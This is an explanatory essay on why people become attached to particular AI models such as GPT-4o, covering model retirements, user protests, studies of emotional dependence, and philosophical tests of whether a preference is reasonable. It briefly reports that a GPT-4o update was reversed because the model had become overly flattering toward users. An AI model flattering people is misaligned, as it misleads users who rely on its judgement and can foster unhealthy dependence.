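# Attachment to AI models and how to judge whether a preference for one is reasonable

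## What attachment to an AI model is

Attachment to an AI model is an emotional bond with one particular model. People who have it are distressed at losing the model or unwilling to replace it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in May 2024. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back within days because users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Most users had moved to newer models by then, but a minority grieved, and some were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026.

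### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). It was the default for 451 of them, longer than any other model except ChatGPT's original one. Its run as the default ended on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes in which OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models that same day, with no notice period. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered. Users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

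On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o in February. It explained that it had earlier restored the model because some paying users wanted more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI now considered those wishes met, because it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and users could pick a tone such as Friendly or adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Developers kept their access through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model.

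Two objections suggest that the 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. PCMag noted in *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* that free users had to move to GPT-5.2, so a large group who could not choose GPT-4o were presumably counted as not choosing it. People who petitioned against the retirement also objected that ChatGPT had for months been moving users to GPT-5 automatically, and anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. Even 0.1% is several hundred thousand people if ChatGPT's audience was anywhere near the roughly 700 million weekly users it had in August 2025. But neither objection is evidence that most users wanted the old model back.

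### Other models, and the campaign for GPT-4o's weights

Reactions to the withdrawal of other models suggest that attachment was not limited to admirers of GPT-4o, which had a reputation for warmth that researchers have since tested. On 2 August 2025, five days before the launch of GPT-5, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described eulogies for the model's voice and a closing "necromantic resurrection ritual". The event was partly theatre, so it is hard to know how much grief the attendees felt.

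OpenAI has since replaced its models faster. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, after less than six months, and its announcement drew a burst of comments, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026). Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, began to reach ChatGPT users on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In late November OpenAI scheduled its retirement from ChatGPT for 23 December, 167 days after that release began. The reason this time was that OpenAI wants the computing capacity for newer models. Banasiak (2026) adds, in the Polish news report *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę*, that the company plans to routinely withdraw models once they are two generations old.

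The reaction to GPT-5.6's retirement was familiar. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans were calling the retirement "painful" and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, from the Spanish site Qué! (2026), described protests on X from people losing their favourite model. These are press accounts of social media posts, so they show that some users minded but not how many. If those users were attached to the model, and not merely annoyed at another change, a bond can form in under half a year.

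GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning in 2026, but *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how their demands had shrunk. In August 2025 they wanted the model back. That autumn they wanted OpenAI to stop passing their messages to other models. From February 2026 some of them asked only for its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone with enough hardware could use to run it. On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as a kind of archive, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba was responding to OpenAI's plan to shut off the earliest API version of GPT-4o on 23 October.

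Support for the campaign was modest and uneven. By 11 October a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, while the February petition for the weights had 472. A vigil outside OpenAI's offices on 28 February drew just over thirty people, who brought several hundred paper cranes. OpenAI had not responded to the request for the weights. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, though preserving weights is a smaller commitment than publishing them.

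### What one name can cover

When people in these disputes speak of losing "4o" or "5.6", they are often treating several things as one. A *model*, strictly, is one particular version of the trained system that produces the answers. If a company trains the system further and its weights change, the result is a new version, even if its name in the menu stays the same. An *assistant* is the product a person uses, such as ChatGPT, and it consists of a model and the software and instructions around it. Those instructions include the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, for example to keep answers short or to decline certain requests. Users seldom see the system prompt, and a company can change the tone of every answer overnight by rewriting it, without changing the model.

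A model's name does not reliably identify what a user is talking to, as GPT-4o shows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model under the same name, then reversed the update because, as Wu recounts, its answers had become too flattering. Anyone who used GPT-4o throughout that month used more than one version of it. In September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had selected. Some of the most devoted users wanted GPT-4o for exactly those conversations.

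One name can also refer to two systems at the same time. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat but left it unchanged in Work and Codex, its products for longer office tasks and for programming. Two colleagues discussing "GPT-5.6 Sol" that August could have been talking about different models. The menu entry "GPT-6" could also lead to different models. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a paying user who chose it got GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the highest one, and might continue with another model after reaching a usage limit.

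The campaign for the weights has the same problem. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It had good reason to name a version. According to Wu, the newest fixed, dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has kept in the API is from November 2024, so anyone who looks there for the GPT-4o they talked to in the summer of 2025 will find an older one.

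People sometimes grow fond of a part of the assistant other than the model, such as its voice. OpenAI is retiring two older voice modes on 11 December 2026. In *ChatGPT Voice Modes Retire 11 December*, KBY Technologies reports a complaint from a Reddit user who had talked for years to a ChatGPT voice named Vale. The new voice mode also has a Vale, but it does not sound quite the same.

### Habit, preference, loyalty and attachment

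Someone may stick with one model out of habit, without being attached to it or having compared it with others. Willison thought many people had used GPT-4o for a year without trying other models, because it was the default and the menu of alternatives was confusing. Losing a habit can still be disruptive, since a person may have built up prompts and routines that suit one model. Platformer distinguished users who had lost a working method of this sort from those for whom the loss felt personal.

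A person prefers one model to another if they would pick it when both cost the same and are equally easy to use. They need not feel strongly about it. Willison quoted a Reddit user who conceded that GPT-5 was the stronger model for coding and complex reasoning but still wanted GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance". The user had reasons for this preference, so a model that was better for those purposes ought to change it.

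Attachment to a model differs from loyalty to the company that makes it, which survives a change of model. A customer loyal to OpenAI would have moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without much fuss. Many of GPT-4o's defenders resisted the change, and some posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions when OpenAI announced the final retirement date.

A person is attached to an AI model if they still miss it when a replacement does every task equally well. One Reddit user wrote "4o wasn't just a tool for me" in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes, and credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* quotes another user who said "He wasn't just a program" about the same model.

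These motives mix in practice, and studies of the protest posts have found both practical and emotional reasons. Altman described both in an August 2025 post, writing that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models users relied on in their work had been a mistake. A refusal to switch is therefore poor evidence of a bond on its own, since the person may only dread rewriting their prompts. Distress that persists once the work is going smoothly again is much better evidence.

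### Felt quality and measured quality

Suppose a man asks two assistants to scale up a bread recipe from four people to ten. The recipe calls for 300 grams of flour, so he needs 750. One assistant congratulates him on baking for a crowd, offers a tip about the crust and tells him to use 650 grams. The other lists only the ingredients, in the right amounts. He may well think the friendly answer is better until he mixes the dough and finds it too wet.

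A model's *felt quality* is how good it seems to the person using it. Its *measured quality* is how well it does on a stated task, judged by a check that does not depend on the user's impression. Here the check is a multiplication. Felt quality has real value, and if the man wanted company in the kitchen, the friendly assistant gave him something the bare list did not. But he can't use felt quality to work out how much flour he needs.

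OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol contains a claim of each kind. In a test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. This is measured quality, although OpenAI ran the test itself and the result has little bearing on tasks such as writing fiction. OpenAI also wanted the model to *feel* the same whether it answered at once or took longer to think, and only users can report whether it does.

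Some of the qualities people value in a model have no ready test. Willison, who mostly uses ChatGPT for research and programming, read the Reddit user's remark about GPT-4o and admitted, "Emotional nuance is not a characteristic I would know how to test!" A quality may exist even if nobody has measured it, but the user then has only an impression of it and no way to correct that impression if it is wrong.

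### What causes a preference, and whether it is justified

What caused a preference for a model and whether that preference is justified are separate questions. People tend to treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second, usually to dismiss somebody, as in "You only like it because it flatters you" or "because you're used to it." Either explanation may be true, and the model may still be the best one for that person's purposes. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a view because of where it came from.

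Suppose a woman uses a certain model because it was the default when she signed up. That reason has nothing to do with the model's quality, but the model may still happen to be the one that suits her work best. Now suppose a man chooses a model after carefully comparing several for a week, and a month later the company changes the version behind the name. His preference may no longer be justified, even though he formed it carefully.

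Causes do matter in one respect. The woman would have grown just as comfortable with a worse model if it had been the default, so her comfort is no evidence that her model is good. She may still be right that it is, but she needs other evidence.

The users now mourning GPT-5.6 are in much the same position. Their fondness for it is neither proof that GPT-6.2 is worse nor a reason to dismiss their complaint. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 followed especially hard instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6, but this does not settle the matter because, as KBY Technologies pointed out, the people complaining are comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-5.6. KBY advised anyone who writes with GPT-5.6 to try a few of their usual prompts on GPT-6.2 and compare the answers while both models are still available, which in ChatGPT means before 23 December.

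## Why people grow attached to one model

People grow attached to an AI model mostly for the same reasons they grow attached to other people or to possessions. Conversation draws them in, habits and skills build up with use, and losing something hurts. Researchers have studied these causes mainly by reading what people posted when a company changed or withdrew a model, and by having volunteers talk to ChatGPT every day and measuring how they felt. The posts express strong feelings but come from people who chose to protest, while the volunteers were more ordinary users who had only four weeks to form a bond.

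### The pull of conversation

People respond socially to a machine that behaves somewhat like a person, even when they know it is a machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued this about computers and televisions in 1996, long before computers could keep up a conversation. An AI model gives people much more to respond to, because it writes in the first person, makes small talk and keeps much the same manner from day to day.

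*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured emotional dependence among other outcomes. Emotional dependence here means distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to attachment. In this randomised trial, 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one. The neutral voice's system prompt called for a professional manner, and the engaging voice's for a more expressive one. Participants also received a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic or no topic, which made nine groups.

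People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But for a given amount of time, people who typed ended up more dependent than people who used either voice, and they told the chatbot more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because people who read the answers can imagine whatever voice and character they like, and because typing is more private. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself affected. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a more human-sounding assistant produces a stronger bond.

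One result looks like a social response to a machine. Researchers randomly assigned participants a male- or female-sounding voice, and those given a voice of the opposite sex ended up lonelier and more dependent. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers over nearly 400,000 real conversations and found most signs of emotion three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, voice had no such effect. The most likely explanation is that people who want emotional contact choose voice.

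Some bonds with AI resemble the one a viewer forms with a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named such one-sided relationships *parasocial* in 1956. Unlike the presenter, a chatbot answers the user, and its answers are about the user. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, argue that this makes bonds closer, at least with AI companions, which are apps built for friendship or romance. They surveyed 101 users of Replika, one such app. On average, the users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They came from Reddit forums about the app and felt no closer to their colleagues than to brands and apps, so they may have been unusually solitary to begin with.

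When Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode. But that minority can feel strongly. In the protest over GPT-4o, one user who had a companion called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, points out that such users tied the companion's identity to the model rather than the app, so they saw the companion as gone even though they still had ChatGPT.

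Friends usually become close by confiding in each other a little at a time and finding that it goes well. A chatbot makes confiding easy, since it is available at any hour, never seems bored and has no mutual friends to tell. Wu cites a study in which Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 Replika users for twelve weeks. The users' relationships with the chatbot mostly grew gradually, too, although some people disclosed far more than others.

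The trial complicates this account. At a given level of use, participants assigned a personal topic each day ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Answering a set question about a treasured memory is not much like confiding, though, so the account may well still be right. More surprisingly, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence among the people who talked longest. The researchers wonder whether these people had begun to rely on the chatbot for advice and decisions, which would be less sentimental than the attachment expressed in eulogies for GPT-4o.

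### Familiarity, skill and stored context

People tend to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, a pattern psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, which gave users time to grow fond of it in this way. Some assistants also become more familiar by adapting to the user. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Replika bots tend to pick up a person's slang, sentence structure and even typos, which makes them feel more real.

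The evidence that time alone deepens a bond with ChatGPT is weak. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode over three months and tracked signs of emotion such as pet names and expressions of affection. Among those with at least 14 days of use, these signs stayed level or declined for most people and increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

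Someone who uses a model for months also becomes good at using it. They learn which instructions it follows, which mistakes it tends to make and how much of a draft they will have to rewrite. Much of this knowledge applies only to that model, so a better replacement can seem worse for a while because the user hasn't yet learned to work with it. People in the GPT-4o protest described learning the model's quirks and building procedures around its output. A creative professional whom Lai quotes called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

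Practical reasons for staying with a model often come mixed with affection. A model that helped somebody finish a novel, for example, is hard to regard as just a writing tool. Wu sorted protest posts by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. In the category covering help with work, study or daily life and a shared history of working together, 63% of posts also mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.

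Stored context is another reason to stay. An assistant that keeps past conversations, preferences and files saves its user from explaining everything again, and a person who switches usually has to start over. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, quotes a man who uses Google's Gemini for his hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". He thought he could teach Claude the same things in a day, but found the idea too annoying.

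Stored context explains loyalty to an assistant better than it explains attachment to a model. The software around the model stores this context, so a product can change models without losing it. People kept their old conversations when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but for some of them that made things worse, because the new model had the shared history without the old model's manner. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

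### What loss adds

In many experiments, people have asked for more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Someone could therefore use GPT-4o for a year without strong feelings and find that they strongly preferred it on the day it disappeared. Nobody knows how common this was, because the studies of the protest did not ask the same people about their feelings before the withdrawal. But loss cannot have created all of the attachment. In the November 2024 survey, nine months before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, ChatGPT users already appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress at such changes.

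Replika allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written that January and February. The forums went from about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update to 141 negative and 60 positive after it.

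The share of posts that were negative also rose. It had not risen at the same time of year in 2022, and it did not rise after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of roleplay almost certainly caused the outcry.

It is less certain that the outcry was grief. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as mourning, and argue that users felt they had lost the original companion because its personality had changed. In a separate survey of 120 Replika users, people expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or brand, though less than a pet. But in the Reddit posts, sadness was not significantly more common than anger, fear or surprise. Many of these people had also lost a feature they were paying for, which is enough to annoy a customer with no bond to the product. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

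Being denied a choice can itself provoke people. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to win it back. To look for this reaction, Lai searched the GPT-4o posts for phrases about losing a choice and for language about rights and consent. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 14.9% of the others. The rate was highest, at 51.6%, in posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and friendship was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned losing a choice.

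Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 31 posts used the coercive words, so the most striking figure is based on 16 posts. Also, a person who writes that a company "forced" a change on them has already begun making a political complaint, so the word may be part of the protest rather than its cause.

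Later events suggest that notice does not make up for the lack of a choice. OpenAI gave notice of the 2026 retirement, yet Wu found that, over the eight months to March, posting under the protest's hashtag peaked around the retirement date. By then, however, the movement was organised and people knew the model was unlikely to return, which may also explain the peak.

### What the protesters wrote

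Lai gathered English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, and two researchers coded each one by hand. In about 27% of the posts, users showed what Lai calls relational attachment, for example by treating GPT-4o as a friend or partner. In about 13%, they showed "instrumental dependency", meaning they relied on the model for work and other practical purposes, and 6.3% of posts showed both. Almost three in five posts received none of the study's ten codes.

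The 13% probably overstates how many people depended on GPT-4o for their work. Only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, were coded for productivity and automated tasks. Most of the other posts in the 13% seem to have qualified under a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected and understood.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English reactions in the first two days and found that expressions of attachment were about twice as common in Japanese. Wu covered a much longer period and many more languages. The three studies differ greatly in size and method.

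| Study | Posts | Period | Who coded them | Posts expressing a bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | Two researchers | 27% |
| Naito | 150: 74 Japanese, 76 English | 8–9 August 2025 | Naito and GPT-5 | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English |
| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 15% of those clear enough to classify |

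The shares differ partly because Wu and Naito counted different things. Wu's 15% includes only posts that gave trust, emotional support or the relationship as a *reason* for keeping GPT-4o, and most posts gave no reason. Naito placed each post in a single category and, when in doubt, chose the more emotional one. This rule may also have widened the gap between the languages, since more of the Japanese posts had an ambiguous emotional tone.

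Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves through their relationships and so experience the change as the loss of a partner, while English speakers turn to protest, irony and jokes. The difference in the posts is large, but the study did not measure how users saw themselves. Over 90% of the sample came from X, where Japanese and English speakers may simply post differently. Nearly a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes and other items that fitted no category, and people who posted memes may also have been grieving.

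Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style and quality of response, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. A post could count toward two of these categories. A third of the posts about rights gave no other reason, so some people objected to the withdrawal without claiming any bond with GPT-4o. These shares could still change, because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, against five models and one human reader, with moderate to good agreement.

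None of this shows how common attachment is among people who use AI. People who were content to switch to GPT-5 had no reason to post under #Keep4o. Those who did post had an audience that included OpenAI's chief executive, and they may have exaggerated their grief to get the model back. The ten most active accounts in Lai's collection wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. Even Wu's 6,270 accounts are a small fraction of the several hundred thousand people who may still have been choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement. The posts are good evidence that some people were strongly attached, and of how those people explained their attachment to others.

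### Heavy use and dependence

The OpenAI and MIT studies avoid part of this problem, because their participants were not protesting. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the thousand heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users showed more emotion on every measure, but most of them almost never showed any given sign, while a few showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore miss the people whom a withdrawal hurts most.

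In the trial, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. Trusting the chatbot more, seeing it as a friend and having used companion apps before all predicted dependence. People who attach strongly to others, or who avoid their own emotions, tended to end up lonelier. Final scores also depended heavily on starting scores, and someone already dependent after the first week was likely to be dependent after the fourth.

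These findings do not show that heavy use *causes* dependence. The researchers randomised the mode and topic of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, and those with less social contact at the start did use it slightly more. The researchers measured trust and friendship only at the end, when a dependent person might well describe the chatbot as a friend. Participants were on average a little less lonely after four weeks, and also less sociable, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could account for both changes.

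The sample has weaknesses too. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so those who disliked talking to a chatbot every day may have dropped out. Participants used the chatbot for an average of just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, which is probably far less time than many of the people who mourned GPT-4o spent with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average dependence after the first week was only 1.45.

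The trial's main limitation for studying attachment to one model is that every participant used GPT-4o, so the trial cannot show whether a dependent user needed GPT-4o in particular or would have been as content with another chatbot. To test this, researchers would have to replace the model partway through for some participants and keep it the same for the rest.

### Loyalty without strong feeling

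Most people who stay with one assistant have never publicly mourned it. Surveys suggest that using only one is also unusual, though the figures vary with the sample and the question. In *LLMartini* (2025), which describes a tool for combining answers from several models, 93% of the people surveyed used two or more models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active, fairly tech-savvy users, who used 2.8 platforms on average, and only 17.6% of them used just one.

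Many people who try several AI assistants still rely mainly on one. The best figures for the general public come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI. Zou, who works at the company Profound, found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different ones for different kinds of task. More than a third had therefore tried another assistant and still relied mainly on one for everything. People who divide their work between assistants often do so for practical reasons rather than out of attachment. For example, one person in *One Is Not Enough* developed ideas for an application essay with ChatGPT, then used Claude to polish the draft's style.

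Some people change their main assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 14 of the 45 Claude users had switched to it as their primary tool, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Claude users who used more models at once tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some were still looking for something better. These numbers are small, and they cover switches between products, not how often someone who stays with ChatGPT picks a different model from its menu.

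Developers can switch models more easily than most people, yet they do not simply buy the cheapest. *State of AI* (2026) analysed use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. No single model dominated, but price explained little of which ones people used. *State of AI* argues that switching can become difficult, both technically and because of habit. Not all of this use was businesslike, as over half the use of open models, whose weights anyone can download, was for roleplay and storytelling.

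Habit probably explains much of the loyalty in the general public as well. Zou asked people why they used their main assistant. People who mainly used Claude gave habit less weight than any other group and stressed how well the product suited them, but even they rated habit 3.3 out of 5.

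## When a preference for one model is reasonable

Whether it is reasonable to prefer one AI model depends on the reasons, and different kinds of reason need different tests. The claim that a model makes fewer mistakes could turn out to be false, while enjoying its manner is only a matter of taste. Most people who prefer a model have several reasons and have to separate them before they can tell which ones are sound.

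### Five reasons for preferring model A

A grant writer for small charities, for example, might have access to two models, A and B, at the same price and prefer A. She might give a colleague five reasons: it makes fewer mistakes, its tone suits her, she knows how to work with it, she has used it through a hard year, and she approves of the company that makes it.

Her claim that A makes fewer mistakes is factual, and she could be wrong about it. It is too vague to check until she says which mistakes she means, such as a budget that doesn't add up, an invented statistic or an answer that exceeds the funder's word limit. Then she has to count them in drafts that both models produced from the same instructions. If B makes fewer, she no longer has this reason to prefer A.

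She likes A's tone, and that is a matter of taste. Nobody can tell her that she doesn't enjoy reading A's drafts, even if most people prefer B's. But if she says that the tone suits funders, she is making another factual claim, and she may be wrong about what funders like. She could also be wrong that the tone is what she likes. If she couldn't tell A's drafts from B's without seeing the names, she would be responding to the name.

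The grant writer already knows how to work with A, and switching to B would take time. She can't recover the hours she spent learning A, so only the hours she would need to learn B should count. Suppose a new model takes someone ten hours to learn and then saves them half an hour a week. They break even after twenty weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol will have lasted just under 24 weeks in ChatGPT, so a person who switched to it on the first day would save about two hours overall. But A's maker may withdraw A soon too, and much of the grant writer's skill with it would then be useless.

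She formed a bond with A during the hard year. Perhaps A helped her keep working while her father was ill. She would still be grateful for that even if B wrote better applications, so she can't count errors to decide whether the bond is a good reason to prefer A. She has to ask whether the bond is worth keeping, what she gives up for it and whether it is harming her.

Her approval of A's maker is a moral or political judgement that depends partly on her values and partly on facts, such as whether the company really does what she admires it for. She can check it by asking whether she would give B's maker the same credit for the same behaviour. If she would, she has a reason to use A even when B is somewhat better, just as someone might buy from a shop because it treats its staff well. But this reason applies equally to every model the company sells, so it can't explain why she prefers this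 one to its successor. Her approval is also not evidence about how many mistakes A makes.

### Whether people know their own reasons

This sorting helps only if the grant writer has listed her real reasons, and people can misjudge their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would want an AI to draft a reply. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 16 imaginary email requests to a project manager, one for each combination of four factors: whether the request was urgent, hard to answer, novel, and from an important sender. Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have help with, for 750 choices in all. Participants then ranked the four factors by importance.

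On average, participants ranked urgency first, but the correlation between an email's urgency and how strongly they wanted help with it was about zero. For effort, the correlation was 0.597. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easy to remember because they are stressful, and that needing to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking.

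Participants ranked urgency and effort almost level, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so the researchers overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Participants badly overrated urgency, but they knew that effort mattered. The error also made little practical difference. Weighting the factors by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on people's actual choices, even though the researchers had derived those last weights from the same choices.

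The study is only indirect evidence about choosing between models, because it measured when people want help, not which model they want it from. The emails were imaginary, and participants had no favourite model to defend. So it can't show that the grant writer has misjudged her reasons, but it does give her some cause to doubt the order she puts them in, especially if the respectable ones come first. "It makes fewer mistakes" is easier to tell a colleague than "it got me through last winter". She may learn more by asking whether she would still use A for the same work if B turned out to be more accurate. If she would, accuracy is not her main reason.

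### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a general test under which a desire is rational if it would survive vivid awareness of the relevant facts, and irrational otherwise. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly calls the available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and sees whether the desire remains. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", but he allowed only facts and logic into it. He excluded praise, rewards, relaxation exercises and the prestige of an adviser because they could introduce somebody else's values.

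Vividness matters because people can know a fact without being much affected by it. The grant writer may know that A sometimes invents statistics and still trust it until she pictures a funder ringing the charity to ask where a number came from. To apply the test properly, she would compare both models' errors side by side, work out how long B would take to learn, read about what A's maker has done, and think honestly about how she uses A on bad days. If she found that B was more accurate, she would probably stop wanting to use A for its accuracy but still like its tone, since B's greater accuracy doesn't make A's sentences any less pleasant.

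Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, objects to Brandt that we should judge a desire by whether it *should* survive the facts, rather than whether it would, because people can lose desires for bad reasons. A person who wants tripe for dinner might lose their appetite after repeatedly picturing where it comes from, but only because they are squeamish. Hubin sees nothing irrational in their eating tripe in the meantime. He contrasts this with an investor who wants to buy shares that are about to crash. She should drop that desire, because she wants the shares only to make money and they will lose it.

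Hubin's distinction between desires that serve a further purpose and desires that don't applies to the grant writer. She wants an accurate model because she wants sound applications, so if A is inaccurate, she should stop wanting it for that purpose. Her liking for A's tone serves no further purpose. If she read a detailed account of how companies tune a model's friendliness and stopped finding A's tone charming, she would lose a pleasure, but she wouldn't have been irrational to enjoy it before.

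Sennett worries that Brandt's test counts too many desires as rational. Brandt accepted that some likings, firmly learned at an early age, would resist any amount of information, and he counted them as rational. Sennett replies that an alcoholic who has lost his job and family and still can't stop drinking would then have a rational desire to drink. He suggests that desires may fall into three classes. Facts weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and leave unchanged those that are neither.

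This suits tastes better than Brandt's own scheme, which counts even a liking for chatty prose as either rational or irrational. It also matters for the grant writer's bond with A. If the bond survives everything she learns, that doesn't prove it is good for her, because a harmful dependence might survive too.

### What it means if a liking came from familiarity

Whether a preference is reasonable depends partly on where it came from. Suppose the grant writer learns that she came to like A mainly because she used it every day. This should affect her belief that A makes fewer mistakes differently from her taste for A. If the belief came from her liking, she should hold it less firmly until she has checked the drafts, because she would have come to like a less accurate model too.

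Someone who likes a model's tone can be claiming only that they enjoy it, so learning that they came to like it by using the model doesn't prove them wrong. Many coffee drinkers learned to like coffee by drinking it, and knowing this doesn't make the coffee taste worse. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a desire can be irrational only because of a belief behind it. Hubin illustrates this with someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because they believe in vampires. Liking a certain tone needn't depend on any belief.

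Where a preference came from sometimes matters. If a user likes model A's tone because it sounds like someone who has checked the figures, she ought to like it less once she finds that the figures are often wrong. Even a simple matter of taste should count for less in her decision if it came from familiarity, because a month with model B might well give her a taste for B, and she would then have gone without the pleasure only for a few weeks.

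### Valuing one particular model

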